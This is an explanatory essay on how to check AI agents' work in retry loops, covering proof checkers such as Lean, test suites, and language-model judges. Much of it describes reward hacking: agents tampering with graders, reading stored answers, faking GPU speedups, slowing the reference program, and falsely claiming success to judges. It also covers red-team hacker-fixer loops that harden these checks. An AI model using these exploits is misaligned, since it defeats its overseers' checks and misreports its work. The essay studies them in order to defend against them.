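The loop has to draw the tests at random after the agent submits its candidate, because the bound depends on the candidate being fixed before the tests are chosen. An agent that knows the 300 inputs in advance can store the answers, pass every test and be wrong almost everywhere else. Drawing new tests for each attempt prevents this. It also lets the loop report every failure in full, since old inputs help with new ones only where the agent has learned something about the task. If the random number generator restarts from the same seed for each attempt, it produces the same tests again, so the agent could pass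 by storing their answers.

Even when done properly, random testing limits only the average error over the inputs it draws from. A login function that wrongly accepts one password in a million passes 300 random tests 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who learns that password will use it every time. The same problem arises, less severely, with the historian's records if most of the questions concern 1900.

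### A random check that works for every input

Some problems have a structure that lets a random check catch even a single error. Suppose an agent multiplies two large matrices of whole numbers, A and B, and submits the product C. Comparing 300 randomly chosen entries with the correct values would almost certainly miss one wrong entry in a million. Freivalds' check instead draws a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether

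A(Br) = Cr.

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes at most three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method of multiplying A by B.

If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of the vector Dr is D_ij × r_j plus terms that do not depend on r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r_j makes that entry zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, wherever the error is and however the agent chose it.

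For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent submits 51 instead of 50. The check misses the error with the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0), which multiply the wrong entry by zero, but catches it with (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each new vector halves the chance of a false acceptance, so using 15 per attempt keeps the total risk below 5% over 1,000 attempts. With exact arithmetic, the check never rejects a correct product.

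Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove a general result of this kind for a person who questions a language model. If there is a known limit on how often each check passes a false claim, and that limit holds whatever the model answers, the person can choose in advance how low to keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim. Weaker checks need more repetitions. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by picking one of its J requirements at random, which exposes a conflict, if there is one, with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and one conflict, 300 random picks find the conflict about 95% of the time, whereas checking all 100 requirements would certainly find it. Freivalds' check is stronger because a single wrong entry makes it fail for half of all possible vectors.

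### Searching against a proof checker

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, and a computer can verify the proof using a proof checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, so the agent can find the proof by any means, including luck.

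When a pass guarantees correctness, it makes sense to allow many retries. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a system called Goedel-Prover tried up to 25,600 proofs for each of its hardest problems. With the thin test suites that Stroebl and colleagues studied, the best limit was often under ten tries.

A plain retry loop can produce new mathematics. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), the best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and running Lean solved the same nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones. Most attempts still fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 Erdős problems,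 chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none.

In autumn 2026, searches that used Lean as the check settled some of the best-known open problems in the theory of computing. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than standard methods do. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which states that the permanent, a close relative of the determinant, cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs come with Lean versions, and Aaronson (2026),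 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers them certified well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

In the same month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to obtain a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). That is too long for anyone to review by reading. A sound check lets people trust a proof without understanding it, as long as they understand the theorem.

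### Proofs of the wrong statement

According to Lean's manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. It defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This claim is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

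An agent told to prove this version would use up its budget, as it would on other statements that an error has made too strong. Errors that make a statement too weak produce passes instead. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 by finding a trivial proof of a formal statement weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask, and nobody had noticed the error until then. A search over many problems tends to find such cases first, just as the poorly checked tasks in the earlier backlog left the loop first.

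Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), who describe the Aristotle case in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, also looked for similar faults in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 statements, counting duplicates between versions. The checkers could certify the defect for 398 of the findings. Many of the rest concern arithmetic that works differently in Lean, where 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives zero.

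One faulty problem defined the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. The definition did not exclude 0, which it counted as a period of every sequence, so no sequence could satisfy the requirement. Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from an impossible assumption.

Other faults make a statement unprovable, which hides a prover's ability. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, two provers that had solved none of them succeeded on some, one solving three and the other two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) had already found 16 unprovable problems in a popular benchmark, and others that left out part of the question or added assumptions that made the problem easier.

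Language models can help find mismatches, but someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean still has to decide whether the formal statement is right. In tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Checking a statement can also be a large job. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and it argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that make it easier to prove.

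A Lean file can also prove something other than the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with Lean code for one of the paper's corollaries.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying text. An AI translator can replace a faulty argument with a valid one, so a successful check of the formal proof does not show that the written argument is correct. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. A formal proof of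 the right statement is enough for a user who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but if the user wants a written argument to learn from or build on, someone has to check that argument too.

### Programs with weak specifications

Formal proofs can also show that a program meets its specification, but a program's specification is often harder to get right than the statement of a theorem. If the specification requires only that a sorting function return a list in ascending order, a sound verifier will accept a function that always returns an empty list. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

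The danger is greater if the agent also writes the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that a verified program then certifies "whatever the model chose to state". A model can unintentionally choose a trivial specification. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list has a length of at least zero, which holds for both faulty and correct programs.

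A first defence is to stop the agent from changing the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trains models to write verified programs in the language Dafny, and counts a pass as genuine only if the agent has left the requirements unchanged. Otherwise an agent could require the input array to be empty and then prove that its sorting program works. The study also rejects commands that tell Dafny to assume a fact or skip a proof. In *SpecRL* (2026), the model writes the specification itself and gets no reward for such assumptions or for requirements that are always true.

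Other tools test whether a specification rules anything out. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which generates formal models of distributed systems, uses mutation testing, which deliberately changes a model and looks for properties that still hold. *SWE-Proof* (2026) builds specifications for real software issues and checks whether each is too weak, meaning that a program could satisfy it and still fail a test that the correct fix passes. Its proofs also rely on axioms about the surrounding code, because verifying every function that a fix calls would be too much for the verifier. A mistake in an axiom could make a proof worthless even if the specification is correct.

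### Axioms, interference and bugs in the checker

Axioms are a simple way to cheat in Lean as well. An agent can declare the desired theorem as an axiom, then prove it in one line by citing that axiom. ProverBench contained 199 axioms of the kind that Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof, has a similar effect because later proofs can cite the unproved statement. Lean's manual recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything a proof assumes. Anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms needs an explanation.

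That command does not protect against code that interferes with Lean while it runs. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way for a program running in the same process as the kernel to make the kernel accept any theorem. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), such a program already had cruder ways to do this. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, comparator builds the agent's proof inside a sandbox, and the kernel then checks an exported copy out of the agent's reach. Comparator also confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file.

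Isolation does not help if the kernel itself is wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1 eventually. The proof contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it because a check was missing in its handling of certain definitions. The bug worked even with comparator, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

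The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, inferred that such checkers add little, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, weakens this argument. The proof passed both programs because of two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda, and nanoda's developer had fixed the latter a week earlier. A further search with an AI system from OpenAI found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The benefit of a second checker depends on how independent its errors are of the kernel's. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

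Lean now makes such cross-checks routine. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command `lake check --paranoid`, which runs a proof through four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the compiler that built it. A translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust, provides a separate check on the compiler.

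Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But agents can benefit from bugs without looking for them. In 2025, at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because a fault outside the kernel made Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never properly checked. There is no evidence that the model knew about the fault, but a loop that stops at the first reported success would still have returned those proofs.

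## How incomplete tests are exploited and how they are hardened

Few tasks have a check that accepts only correct work, so most retry loops rely on ordinary test suites and scoring scripts, which let some wrong outputs through. Developers can harden these checks by finding and fixing their weaknesses, but every fix has limits, and some make the check reject correct work.

### Behaviour that no test covers

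The simplest way for a wrong program to pass is to be wrong only in behavior the tests don't check. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this is possible on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write incorrect patches that still passed each project's tests, and it succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks. It succeeded on nine in the first round and on the other five only after reading the logs of its failed attempts, so feedback helped it find the gaps. The audit used only one attacking model and three rounds, so 14 is a minimum.

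Rajan then looked at the public results of 134 submissions to the benchmark. Among tasks that human developers had rated as equally difficult, the submissions' success rate was 14 percentage points higher on the weakly tested ones. This suggests that real agents benefit from gaps in the tests, but the evidence is weaker than the number of submissions implies, because all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks. The 14 weakly tested tasks may also be easier for reasons that the ratings miss.

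Extra tests help most where the existing ones are sparse. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, had agents extend their own code over 5 to 15 steps. One agent's page-layout program passed every public test but got the size of floats (boxes that text flows around) wrong. Two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden ones. Tests that combine features can also help, as they did on SpecBench's database task, but there are far too many combinations to test them all.

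Tests also need to catch programs that do almost nothing. In the page-layout task, one property has the same value for most elements, so a program that always printed that value would usually get the property right. The verifier therefore gives credit for an element only if all its values are correct. The tests for an interpreter of the programming language Lua include programs that must stop with an error, because an interpreter that ignored errors would run all the other test programs to the end.

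Generating inputs at grading time stops an agent from storing the answers, but the grader then needs a source of correct answers for the new inputs. When the task is to speed up an existing library, the original version can supply them. Where the official tests are public, *Multi-step SWE* also grades on modified versions of those tests, with answers the agent has never seen.

### Answers the agent can find

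Besides the official fix in a project's history, agents may find the expected outputs or a finished program that does the job. *Multi-step SWE* tested its own verifiers by attacking them. In one task, a program that only read the stored expected outputs passed 62 of 133 cases. In another, a submission passed by running a hidden copy of the official tool.

The remedy is to remove the later history, cut off the network and keep expected outputs where only the grader can read them. The developers also scan the agent's files, including compressed ones, for copied code. These measures cannot remove what a model remembers from training. The tasks come from public projects, so the developers do not rule out that some answers came from memory.

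### Grading in the agent's workspace

If the verifier runs in the environment where the agent worked, the agent can tamper with the tools the verifier relies on, such as the test runner. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks, because their verifiers ran the tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify. Making the test files read-only, as in ImpossibleBench, does not protect the rest of the container.

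A safer verifier copies the agent's source code into a fresh environment, rebuilds the program and runs it as a user who cannot write the score. *Multi-step SWE* does this and gives no credit if fewer tests run than expected. However, the verifier still has to run the agent's code, and the copied files can contain tampering. In one of the developers' attacks, the submission included its own test runner, which reported every test as passing, so the verifier now loads its own runner first.

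### Changes that nobody asked for

A check can confirm that an agent did everything the user requested and still miss extra actions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) gives an example from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps. The agent has to send a payment request to each coworker who has not paid for a dinner. A correct run sends three requests, but a run that sends one of them twice also passes because the tests match requests to people without counting them.

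Abrich repeated the last action of a correct run on 48 AppWorld tasks. On six of them, the repeat created a duplicate record and the tests still passed. In WorkArena, where agents fill in web forms, the verifier passed all 36 runs that also filled in a field the instructions didn't mention. A script on the page was supposed to record such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the record. Checking after every entry caught many of these errors, but not when the agent filled in an extra text field last.

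None of the runs with missing or wrong work led to a confirmed false acceptance. Abrich designed the errors after reading the verifiers' code, so these counts show that the gaps exist but not how common they are.

Retry loops make duplicate actions more likely. If an attempt sends a payment request and then fails at a later step, the next attempt may send the request again. Grading in a separate environment does not help, because the agent has not tampered with the verifier.

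The general remedy is to compare the whole final state with the starting state and reject any change the task doesn't require. Abrich tried a narrower repair, adding a count to the AppWorld tests. It rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs, but it also accepted an earlier run in which an agent had started playing music unasked, because the count catches only duplicates. A full comparison would catch the music, but it would also detect the incidental changes that correct work makes, such as the notification, ID and timestamp created by a payment request. Someone has to list the allowed changes, and if the list is incomplete, the check rejects correct work.

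### Speed without the work

An agent scored on speed can raise its score by skipping the computation. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels and found six ways programs got credit for a kernel that did nothing useful. Some called the standard operation they were supposed to replace, and others passed its result through a kernel that only copied it. The rest ignored the kernel's output, put the kernel in a branch that never ran, never called it, or ran a kernel that changed nothing.

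Such a program can give the right output, so comparing outputs does not expose it. Tehrani and colleagues therefore start at the program's entry point, follow every name it mentions, and require that at least one leads to a kernel. This catches a kernel that the program never calls, but not one that copies its input or sits in an unused branch, because the program still mentions its name. They use GPT-5 as a judge for those cases.

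Other exploits distort the timing. In *Multi-step SWE*, a program appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster by storing its outputs and returning them for repeated inputs. The reference solution made the function 38 times faster. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call.

### The hacker–fixer loop

The same kinds of exploit appear in many benchmarks, and repairing each one by hand is slow. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, measured the problem on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work in a terminal. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass without doing the task, and hid the verifier's code from them. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

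*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) were exploitable, based on the same number of successful exploits. The additional exploitable tasks all come from the overlapping Terminal-Bench benchmarks, so the difference probably reflects how the researchers removed duplicate tasks. Both figures show what agents can do when told to cheat, not how often they would cheat unprompted.

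A single task can have several weaknesses. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by faking the software package, the running process or the program that reports the resolutions. Patching one of these exploits leaves the other two, so the search for exploits has to continue after each patch.

The hacker–fixer loop automates this with three agents. The hacker gets up to three tries per round to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier to reject the exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the new verifier only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds.

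Two additions widen the search. The hacker can read the verifier's code, although the agents it stands in for cannot, and the fixers share patches between tasks that use the same grading code. KernelBench's GPU tasks share a verifier, and the final version of the verifier for the first task consisted of defences that fixers had developed on 13 other tasks.

Zhong and colleagues used a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as hacker and fixer, then tested the hardened verifiers against stronger models.

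| Share of runs that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench: published exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench: published exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
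| Terminal-Bench: honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench results come from one task, which represents the others because they all use the same verifier. Hardening worked less well on the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, which are far more varied. If half of all Terminal-Bench runs were honest and half were attacks, honest runs would make up 66% of passes before hardening and 80% after. Retries help attackers too. Individual attacks beat the hardened verifiers 17% of the time, but at least one of three attacks succeeded on 30% of tasks.

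### Why the loop needs a solver

The hardened KernelBench verifier reached its 98% pass rate for honest attempts only after Zhong and colleagues corrected it. To save time, they had checked each KernelBench patch against a fixed reference solution instead of using a solver. The fixer blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels, which the task instructions demonstrate but the reference solution does not use. The resulting verifier rejected every attack, but also every honest solution. The researchers then showed the fixer the rejected honest solutions and relaxed two of the defences.

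On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash did act as the solver, but the pass rate of honest runs still fell by 11 points. A successful solver run shows only that the verifier still accepts one way of doing the task. In a task about debugging a logistic regression (a statistical model), the fixer added a comparison with reference gradients. This blocked agents that faked the result, but it also rejected solutions that added regularisation, a standard technique against overfitting. Part of the drop may also come from wrong solutions that the old verifier had accepted, since only the verifier scored the honest runs.

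### Hardening against stronger attackers

In the follow-up, Zeng and colleagues first move grading to a separate environment and copy over only the files the task calls for. They then run a hacker–fixer loop for up to 15 rounds, with more safeguards for honest work. A reviewer model looks at each patch, every available correct solution must still pass, and a solver must complete the task from scratch.

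The last safeguard caught an error that the others missed. One patch had passed all 11 stored solutions but had shortened the list of files to copy. The solver then wrote a valid program that failed because it needed one of the missing files, and the fixer put that file back on the list.

GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in this way for about $1.45 per task. Three stronger models then attacked the hardened tasks, and Claude Opus 5 was the most successful.

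| Share of Claude Opus 5's runs that succeeded | Original | Separate grading only | Fully hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks guided by published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separate grading stopped most of the published exploits, which tamper with the tools around the tests. It did little against an attacker that could read the verifier's code. Even after full hardening, the three models succeeded in 40% to 63% of such attacks. On KernelBench, Claude Opus 5 beat the hardened verifiers in 81% of attempts when it could read their code and in none when it couldn't.

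The last row of the table is the relevant one for many retry loops, because a coding agent can often read the tests it has to pass.

The ablations show a trade-off between blocking attacks and accepting honest work. Without the three safeguards, attacks with access to the code succeeded slightly less often (57.5%), but honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time. Repeated rounds also blocked more attacks than a single repair. When the fixer made only one repair, based on up to 15 exploits collected in advance, attacks with access to the code still succeeded at least 72.5% of the time.

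A KernelBench task that averages the entries of a large array shows why one repair is rarely enough. The hacker first tampered with the saved reference outputs, then read them, then changed the reference program. After repairs blocked all three exploits, it returned correct results only when the verifier was checking them and skipped the work during timing. When the verifier also checked the timed runs, the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The final repair gives every timed run a new input of about 8 gigabytes, so a trustworthy measurement takes more computing.

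### When a model writes the missing tests

Language models can write tests far faster than people, but Rajan's audit found that many of those tests are wrong. For 11 SWE-bench tasks that needed repair, a model wrote tests to block known exploits, and a model acting as judge decided whether each test would work. The judge considered 10 of the 11 tasks repaired. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. One worked as intended, and six failed on the correct solution. One of the six checked that a function decoded HTML, but the function is meant to encode it.

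Rajan therefore ran every new test on the reference solution before asking the judge. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Only 3 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired when the model could not replace the rejected tests, compared with 9 when it could try again. A simple request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for a different approach.

A test that fails on correct work can do more harm than a missing one. It can make the loop accept only wrong answers, like the leap-year test that wrongly expected "yes" for 2100. At the rate Rajan found, a suite of three generated tests would be free of such errors only about one time in 18, if the errors were independent. The rate may be lower elsewhere, because the sample covers only 11 tasks and tests written to block particular exploits may be harder to get right than ordinary ones.

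Even the figure of 9 repaired tasks depends partly on the judge's opinion. Running a test on the reference solution shows whether it accepts correct work, but showing whether it rejects the exploit would require running it on the exploit too.

### Measuring a check with planted errors

Mutation testing extends this idea to errors that no agent has made yet. The tester makes small changes to a correct program, producing "mutants", and counts how many of the wrong ones the check accepts. The result estimates α, the rate of false acceptance, for errors of that kind. Here are five mutants of the full leap-year rule and their results on the original three tests (2000, 2023 and 2024):

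| Change to the program | Still correct? | Passes the three tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the century rule | no | yes |
| Remove the exception for multiples of 400 | no | no |
| Test for divisibility by 2 instead of 4 | no | yes |
| Replace "and" with "or" | no | no |
| Test for divisibility by 25 instead of 100 | yes | yes |

The tests accept two of the four wrong mutants, so α is 50% on this set. The fifth is an equivalent mutant, meaning its change doesn't affect the program's answers, because any year divisible by both 4 and 25 is also divisible by 100. The tests should therefore accept it, and counting it as an error would raise the estimate to 60%.

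Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that automatically treating every mutant that passes the tests as equivalent always gives an estimate of zero, however poor the tests are. In this example, it would remove the first, third and fifth mutants, leaving only the two that the tests reject. They avoid this problem by labelling each mutant as right or wrong before any check runs.

Labels fixed in advance can still be wrong. The new family of defects that exposed weaknesses in the researchers' repaired gates kept a document's structure but removed its content, for example by leaving headings with nothing under them. At first, the gates appeared to have wrongly accepted 21 of 67 such mutants. When the researchers compared each one with the stated requirement, they found that seven had been wrongly labeled as defective. One gate required that a project's tests contain no fixed delays, and emptying the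 tests met that requirement by removing the delays. Without those seven, the gates had wrongly accepted 14 of 60, the 23.3% reported earlier.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had earlier found 47 faults in their own gates, and in every case a check passed because there was nothing to check. One gate required a ledger's debits to equal its credits and every entry to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The repaired gate also requires the original entries to be present.

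Another gate had accepted an operations manual that had all its required headings but no text. The researchers repaired that gate but overlooked three others with the same fault. Their first mutants, which emptied whole files or replaced the contents with filler, could not reveal the fault because they removed the headings too.

### Writing a check without a reference solution

Running the tests on correct work, or on correct work with planted errors, requires a correct solution, which most users of a retry loop do not have. *Veritas* describes a system of the same name in which a coding agent writes the verifier using only the task and its starting files.

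The agent that writes the verifier gets three aids. The first is a list of the evidence the verifier will have when it runs, such as the final files or database. The second is a library of 19,603 rules that tasks often leave unstated, from fields such as law and finance. The third is a set of nine principles, one of which is to accept correct work in any valid form. If the messages from the agent being checked disagree with the final state, the verifier goes by the final state, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. The system also tries the new verifier on work known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files. If the verifier accepts that work, the system has the agent that wrote it rewrite it once.

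Zhang and colleagues removed tasks and candidates with unreliable official verdicts, then compared the generated verifiers with the official ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With every system using GLM-5.2, Veritas scored higher than seven other agent systems on all four benchmarks that check results by running code. Its κ was 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on scientific tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. If the generated and official verifiers each passed half of the candidates, a κ of 0.79 would mean 89% agreement and 0.47 would mean 73%.

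The two lower scores probably better predict performance on new tasks, since the researchers designed the system using tasks from the other two benchmarks. When the agents did produce a working verifier, it erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

### What a failed attack shows

A hardening loop usually ends when the hacker stops finding successful attacks, but another attacker may still find one. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker could not read the verifier's code and the fixers did not share patches. The loop classified the verifier as robust after two rounds, but Claude Opus 4.7 still beat it in 61% of attempts, the same rate as before hardening.

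The number of attempts is also small. A hacker that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three attempts in a row. Even the 0% success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on the fully hardened KernelBench verifier comes from only 49 attempts, so a true rate of up to about 6% remains plausible.

More attempts of the same kind may not find an exploit that earlier attempts missed. KernelBench calculates speedup by comparing a kernel with a reference program, so an agent can also raise its score by slowing down the reference. One hacker did this and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents that could not see the verifier's code never found this trick in 49 attempts, but hackers that could see the code used the trick twice.

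Better tests cannot fix every weakness. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the task needs a different environment for any test to distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation of models as the agent is unlikely to miss exploits the agent would find, because the two have similar training and abilities. That argument no longer holds once a newer model replaces the agent, so users need to repeat the search for exploits after each upgrade.

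## Language models as the judge in the loop

A script can compare a program's output with the right answer, but it cannot tell whether a summary leaves out the main point or a letter to a customer sounds rude. Loops for this kind of work use a language model as the check. The judge receives the task, the candidate output and usually a rubric (a list of what to look for), and returns a score or a verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such judges can agree with people on open-ended text almost as well as people agree with each other. It also lists known weaknesses, including sensitivity to prompt wording and a preference for long answers and for the judge's own output.

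Suppose a teacher asks an agent to explain the leap-year rule to ten-year-olds, and a judge decides whether the explanation is accurate and clear. Unlike a test suite, the judge may reject the explanation on one reading and accept it on the next. A confident tone or a neat layout may also affect the verdict. If the judge is the same kind of model as the agent, it is likely to overlook the same errors.

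### How much a judge's approval is worth

As with any check, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by β/α. For some judges, this ratio is barely above 1. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty school programs. The judges approved over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the wrong feedback. β/α was therefore at most about 1.3, so approval would raise a 50% chance of being correct to 57% at best.

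The model judge in *Gaia2*, a benchmark where agents operate simulated smartphone apps, did better. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared it with human labels on 450 runs. It accepted 83% of the correct runs, but only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. Together with its 72% overall agreement with the human labels, these figures imply that it accepted about a third of the incorrect runs.

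Newer judges can be much stricter. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Sol accepted 10.3% of one agent's failed patches for real software issues, while GPT-5 mini accepted 49.3%. But α also depended on the agent. Among agents working on the same 250 issues, the judges accepted more of the failed patches from agents that resolved more issues (rank correlation 0.94). Iyengar found the same pattern with test suites.

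Agents can also mislead a judge by announcing success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from runs in which the agent wrongly said it had finished. It used AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random real success above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On customer-service tasks, no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge had the full specification of what a correct run should achieve. The judges, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, are now old.

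The judges also rated agents that admitted failure below agents that falsely claimed success in 70% to 82% of comparisons. A loop with such a judge would be more likely to send the honest agent back to work and accept the other agent's output.

### Submitting the same answer again

Suppose the agent's explanation says that every fourth year is a leap year and leaves out the century rule. The judge wrongly accepts it with probability 0.1 on each reading, and the readings are independent. If the agent submits the same text ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is

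1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Resampling replaces each rejected candidate with a new one, but here the wrong answer stays in the loop. If half of all explanations are correct and the judge accepts a correct one 90% of the time per reading, passes become less reliable as the agent resubmits:

| Readings allowed per explanation | Wrong explanations accepted | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
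| 3 | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

With no limit on readings, every explanation passes, and a pass provides no information at all.

Another judge could have the same error rate but give each text the same verdict every time, always accepting the same tenth of wrong explanations. Resubmitting an unchanged explanation to this judge achieves nothing, so both percentages stay at their first-row values. But an agent that revises its work can find out what the judge misses. If the judge accepts anything that ends with a worked example, for instance, the agent can get every later explanation accepted by ending it with one, whether or not the explanation is correct.

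A single accuracy test cannot distinguish these two judges, because both accept 10% of wrong answers. To tell them apart, a user can collect 100 answers known to be wrong and have the judge read each one ten times. If the judge's errors are independent, about 65 answers will pass at least once, whereas if it has a fixed blind spot, the same ten will pass every time. Most judges probably fall between the two.

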